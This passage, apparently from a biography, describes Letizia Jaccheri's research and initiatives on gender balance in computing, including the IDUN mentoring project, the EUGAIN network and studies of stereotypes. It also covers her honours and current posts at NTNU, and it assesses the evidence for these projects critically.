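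Gomez Escribano and Jaccheri also worked on learning technology for people with disabilities, the theme of his postdoctoral research. *Leo con Lula* (2018) introduces autistic children to reading by the global method, in which a child learns to recognise whole words before separate letters. For people with intellectual disabilities, Jaccheri and researchers in northern Norway, Spain and Italy developed games that reward physical activity, including HikePal, a mobile game to encourage walks outdoors. In 2020 the Norwegian group published the plan for a randomised trial of physical activity with individually adapted support from mobile technology. Such a trial can test the effect of the support far better than demonstrating a prototype can, because participants are assigned at random to receive it or not. The work on autism has continued, most recently with *Participatory design of augmented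 reality games for word learning in autistic children* (2025), which reports parents' views on games that place digital images in the child's real surroundings.

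## Gender balance in computing, honours and present role, 2018 to 2026

As a student in Pisa, Jaccheri gave little thought to gender equality, perhaps because so many of her fellow students were women. She says her interest came from Reidar Conradi in Trondheim, in *Technology professor wins two gender equality awards*, a 2021 interview for Kifinfo, a Norwegian website on gender balance in research. While she was an associate professor, a professorship reserved for a woman became available, and Conradi arranged for it to be in computer science so that she could apply. Once she had the post, she wanted to give something back and show that she had been "a good investment".

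She developed a more specific aim while head of department. In 2013 she was pleased to be the first woman in such a post, then noticed that she was the only woman among the faculty's leaders. NTNU had run a programme for female students, the Girl Project Ada, since 1997, but had nothing comparable for women from doctoral level upwards.

Ada invites girls from upper secondary schools to the university, introduces them to role models and employers, and supports those who enrol. In *Diversity Matters*, a 2023 interview, Jaccheri reports that women's share of new computer science students rose from 4% in 2004 to 36% in 2019. She counts quotas among Ada's measures, so the rise does not show how much role models and mentoring achieve on their own. Men may have benefited too, since Norwegian SciTech News (2021) reports that more male students complete their computing degrees when more women study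 with them.

Jaccheri also argues that the make-up of a development team affects what it builds. She gave Kifinfo the example of early airbags, which engineers tested on men weighing 80 kilos and which killed some women and children. She told Norwegian SciTech News that everyone has to take part in specifying, writing and testing software if it is to improve life for everyone. When she speaks to audiences, she also cites a European Commission estimate that greater equality would add two to three trillion euros to the EU's GDP by 2050. She tries to use humour like that in Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's talk "We should all be feminists", because she has learned that listeners react against the message if they take it as an attack.

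### IDUN

With IDUN, subtitled "From PhD to professor", Jaccheri tried to do for researchers what Ada did for students. She led the project, which ran from August 2019 to July 2022 in NTNU's Faculty of Information Technology and Electrical Engineering. It was named after the mathematician Idun Reiten, the faculty's first female professor. According to NTNU's *IDUN*, the faculty and the Research Council of Norway provided its budget of 9.3 million kroner.

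According to an NTNU project flyer, women initially held 22% of the faculty's 581 research posts but only 13.8% of its 125 professorships, or about 17. NTNU attributed the gap to too few women taking master's degrees in these subjects and more of them dropping out at each career stage.

Researchers applied in groups of three to seven, at least half of them women. Each group described its research field, proposed a female "star" in that field as its mentor, offered to host an event and obtained a recommendation from its head of department. NTNU then hired nine women from nine countries as adjunct professors for two years from August 2020, each at 20% of a full-time post. Each of the faculty's seven departments, in Trondheim, Gjøvik and Ålesund, got at least one.

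The mentors guided 35 men and women, from doctoral students to associate professors. NTNU's *About IDUN* describes training for the mentors, who were to take three to five mentees each. The seminars were compulsory. Between seminars, each group worked on a joint research proposal and scientific papers, so the mentees practised work that counts towards promotion while making contacts and planning their careers. NTNU's *IDUN Events* lists separate seminars for mentees and "master classes" for mentors in autumn 2020, and joint meetings in September, February and June.

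Because of the pandemic, only two of the nine mentors had come to NTNU by the time of the Kifinfo interview, and the rest worked online. Jaccheri had also intended the mentors to spend their second year building ties with their departments so that they could become full professors there. She was no longer sure that they had been able to prepare for this.

### Whether the mentoring worked

NTNU's summaries of IDUN give the number of participants but not the number of promotions. Takaoka, Szlavi and colleagues (2022) set out to summarise the project and its consequences in *Where are the female professors in STEM?*. Jaccheri co-authored the paper, so it is an insider's account.

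Jaccheri reports that women's share of professorships in science and technology rose from 13% in 2018 to almost 17% by 2023. She takes the rise as a sign that IDUN had an effect, but it is weak evidence. Her wording leaves it unclear whether she means the faculty or all of Norway, and in a faculty with 125 professors the change would amount to about five women. Many of the mentees were also too early in their careers to become professors within three years, so any rise by 2023 probably came more from hiring, or from promoting women who were already associate professors.

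It is hard to say whether such a rise would meet IDUN's target, an increase of "at least 15-20%" in women at every level by the end of 2022. The share of women professors had to reach about 16% if the increase was meant to be proportional, or about 30% if it was meant in percentage points.

Comparing the mentees' later careers with their colleagues' would not show whether the mentoring helped either. The mentees had volunteered, and their heads of department had recommended them, so they may have had better prospects from the start. As with Kodeløypa, a fair test would need to assign places by lottery.

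More encouragingly, *Unclogging the pipeline*, a study of the American ADVANCE programme, reports that women's representation increased at every rank, including full professor, in the science and engineering colleges it examined. But ADVANCE changed the institution as well as supporting individuals. The colleges formalised the timetable for reviewing associate professors, after which recently hired staff of both sexes gained promotion faster and at more even intervals. This result is a good argument for clear promotion rules, but it provides little evidence about a project like IDUN, in which mentoring was the central measure.

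Jaccheri has since said in *Diversity Matters* that she received her prizes for IDUN too early, because the share of women professors was still low, and that she had mistakenly thought the problem was solved.

### EUGAIN

While IDUN was under way, Jaccheri became chair of a much larger network, the European Network For Gender Balance in Informatics (EUGAIN), which had 200 members in 40 countries by 2023. EUGAIN was a COST Action, a type of European network that receives money for meetings, training and exchange visits but not for the research itself. According to her CV, its budget was 0.56 million euros over four years, a little over half of what she says IDUN cost. The grant was held by Informatics Europe, an association on whose board Jaccheri sat from 2020 to 2022.

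EUGAIN organised its work around five challenges:

- encouraging girls to choose computing when they leave school;
- bringing more women from master's degrees into doctoral study;
- helping women advance from a doctorate to a professorship;
- cooperating with industry and society;
- communicating the results to researchers and the public.

Jaccheri told Kifinfo that everyone has opinions about how to attract schoolgirls, but few people think about the step to a doctorate. Through Ada, Norwegian students in Trondheim learned to build networks and careers, but the department then filled most of its doctoral posts with candidates from abroad, who had received no such help. She wanted them to have the same training.

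In the network's early figures for Europe, more than 80% of the students starting or completing a bachelor's degree in informatics were men. Women received fewer than a quarter of the doctorates in all but a few countries.

EUGAIN's *Research Publications* lists D'Angelo and colleagues' analysis of the gender gap among software engineering academics, as well as the "Equality Maturity Model" by Díaz, Silva and Tuma, a tool for improving gender balance in leadership and other roles. Because of how COST Actions work, this list is better evidence of whom the network brought together than of what its budget paid for.

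In 2023 Jaccheri was also general chair of ACM womENcourage in Trondheim. The conference belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists. She had founded ACM's women's chapter in Trondheim in 2020. Almost 100 people helped organise the conference, which offered more than 60 scholarships to students of both sexes.

According to EUGAIN, the Action ran from 19 October 2020 to 18 October 2024. Many online biographies still describe Jaccheri as its leader, and she is listed as "Action Chair" on her own NTNU staff page.

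### Children's drawings of software engineers

Efforts to recruit teenagers may come late if children have already decided who belongs in computing. In *Draw a Software Engineer Test*, Cutrupi, Zanardi and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas by asking 371 children to draw a person who works in software engineering. Jaccheri was a co-author, and Claudia Maria Cutrupi was her doctoral student. The researchers modelled the test on the older "Draw a Scientist" test, in which children tended to draw ageing white men. They scored each drawing on features taken from earlier studies, then compared groups of children.

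Gender stereotypes were stronger among the older children, according to the summary in *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?* (2025). But all the children drew at about the same time, so the study compares age groups and doesn't follow the same children as they grow up. The groups may differ for reasons other than age, such as having had different teachers or seen different films.

Drawings are also ambiguous, because a child who draws a man may think that women can't do the job, or may know that most people who do it now are men. Showing the second child a woman who programs might be enough to change how she pictures the job.

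In a follow-up, Cutrupi, Zanardi and Jaccheri (2024) gave the test to nine university students on a software engineering course and had them explain their drawings in a questionnaire. *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?* cites this work for the finding that students, and men in particular, reinforce gendered views of the profession. A one-hour session with nine people can show whether the test is usable with adults, but nine is far too few to compare men and women.

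### Women in student projects

The customer-driven courses, in which student teams build software for an outside client, let Jaccheri study what women do once they are in the field. She and Anh Nguyen-Duc had followed women's activities and team dynamics in one such course since 2015. They published early results with Pekka Abrahamsson in *An empirical study on female participation in software project courses* (2019) and presented a fuller study at a conference in 2022.

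*Gender Equality in Software Engineering Education* (Nguyen-Duc and Jaccheri, 2023) found that women were active in project management and in requirements engineering, which involves establishing what the customer needs. They were less active in software architecture and in running Scrum, a method of organising a project in short cycles. The conference gave Jaccheri a best paper award that year, though her CV does not name the winning paper.

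How a teacher might act on this finding depends on how the roles came about, which can't be determined by counting who did what. If teammates push women towards planning and reports, the teacher could rotate the roles. If women choose those tasks because they expect to do them well, compulsory rotation may be unwelcome, and an easier start in the technical work might help more.

Cutrupi, Jaccheri and Sofia Papavlasopoulou returned to the question in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2025. Over the years they studied, women had spread into more roles, such as Scrum master and report manager. This seems to have been mainly because fewer men took those roles, rather than because women became more involved. The researchers had also expected women to be more likely to take highly technical roles in teams led by a woman, but found no significant effect.

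That last result weakens the case for relying heavily on role models, as IDUN did, but does not refute it. A fellow student who leads a team for one term has less influence than an established professor who advises on someone's research for two years, and the team leader may not be a programmer herself.

### Gender and artificial intelligence

Jaccheri's research on AI grew out of the same concern. In 2021 she told Kifinfo that her group was linking the parts of the United Nations' fifth Sustainable Development Goal, on gender equality, to components of AI to find out where the technology might help or hinder. Her example of harm was in recruitment, where a system trained on the records of a mostly male workforce may reject women almost automatically.

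The following year she published *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality* with Ricardo Vinuesa, Maria Teresa Baldassarre and José David Patón-Romero, then a postdoctoral researcher in her group. It is a systematic mapping study, in which researchers search for publications by fixed rules and sort what they find into categories. Such a study can show which parts of a subject researchers have covered or neglected. It makes no new measurements of AI systems, so it cannot establish how often they discriminate.

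Others have since connected this theme with the drawing test. *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?* put the question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found that their answers also portray software engineering as a job for young men. Jaccheri's concern about recruitment applies here too, because an employer who used such a model to sort applications could disadvantage women and older programmers.

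She now lists AI ethics, AI inclusion and bias in AI among her areas of competence. Her 2025 and 2026 papers with Cutrupi are about people in software engineering rather than AI. They include a review of measures to increase gender diversity, also written with Alexander Serebrenik, and a study of women's careers in the Nordic software industry. The study uses "gender-switched personas", which are invented characters whose gender the researchers change.

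### Honours

Jaccheri has been an ACM Distinguished Speaker since 2018, so organisations can invite her to lecture through ACM's speaker programme.

On 7 May 2021 she received the ODA Award for women from ODA-Nettverk, a Norwegian network for women in technology. The jury's reasons, published in ODA-Nettverk's *The winners of the ODA Awards 2021* (2021), included IDUN, the Kodeløypa workshops and her children's book. The jury also credited her with helping to bring nine more women into "top management positions" at NTNU. This appears to refer to IDUN's nine mentors, who were part-time adjunct professors, not managers. NTNU gave her its Gender Equality and Diversity Award later the same year. In *Diversity Matters* Jaccheri dates two equality prizes to 2022, but her CV and reports from the time place both in 2021.

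The third distinction is an Italian knighthood, but the sources disagree about which one. COST's *Professor Letizia Jaccheri receives the Knight of the Order of the Star* (2022) reports that President Sergio Mattarella appointed Jaccheri a knight of the Order of the Star of Italy for her work on gender equality. Stefano Nicoletti, the Italian ambassador to Norway, presented the honour in Trondheim on 3 December 2022. EUGAIN's account is worded almost identically, so it is not independent confirmation. NTNU's staff page instead calls her a dame of the Order of Merit of the Italian Republic, a separate order.

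The Order of the Star seems more likely. COST published its report two days after the ceremony, and the order honours Italians abroad and foreigners for promoting friendly relations between Italy and other countries. Only an official Italian record could confirm which order it was.

### Present posts and activities

Jaccheri remains professor of software engineering at NTNU. From 2019 she was also an adjunct professor at UiT The Arctic University of Norway in Tromsø. Her CV gives the final year of that post as 2023 in one place and 2022 in another, and *Diversity Matters* also gives 2022.

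The CV connects the Tromsø years with building Software for a Better Society, the research group she leads at NTNU. The name reflects a view she set out in COST's *Women in science* (2022), that companies will always aim for profit, so researchers must act as independent advisers. She said her own motivation had been to understand how best to serve people, never to make companies more successful. The group's subjects have included health technology for children, climate neutrality and access to technology for marginalised women.

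Its current projects include TECHlarp, which runs from 2025 to 2027 with money from Erasmus+, the EU's education programme. According to NTNU's *Claudia Maria Cutrupi*, the project uses the arts and gender-inclusive methods to teach science and technology to children and young people, and Cutrupi leads one of its work packages. "Larp" usually stands for live action role-playing, in which players act out their characters. Jaccheri was already using art to draw girls to computing in 2010.

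As an ACM speaker, Jaccheri offers the lecture "AI for All". In her summary, she describes artificial intelligence as "a story about people shaping science and technology". The lecture combines the history of AI with her own career and invites the audience to see themselves as shaping what comes next.

She took a similar approach on 22 January 2026, when she returned to the University of Pisa to open a series of public meetings for students, schools and families. The university announced in *ISA26* (2026) that she would discuss her career in software engineering and international research, with attention to the relationship between AI and people. She also presented her latest book, *Le parole che restano* ("The Words That Remain", La Caravella), which the university describes as a narrative and personal reflection. A picture book by Daniela Rivi, also from 2026, has the same title.
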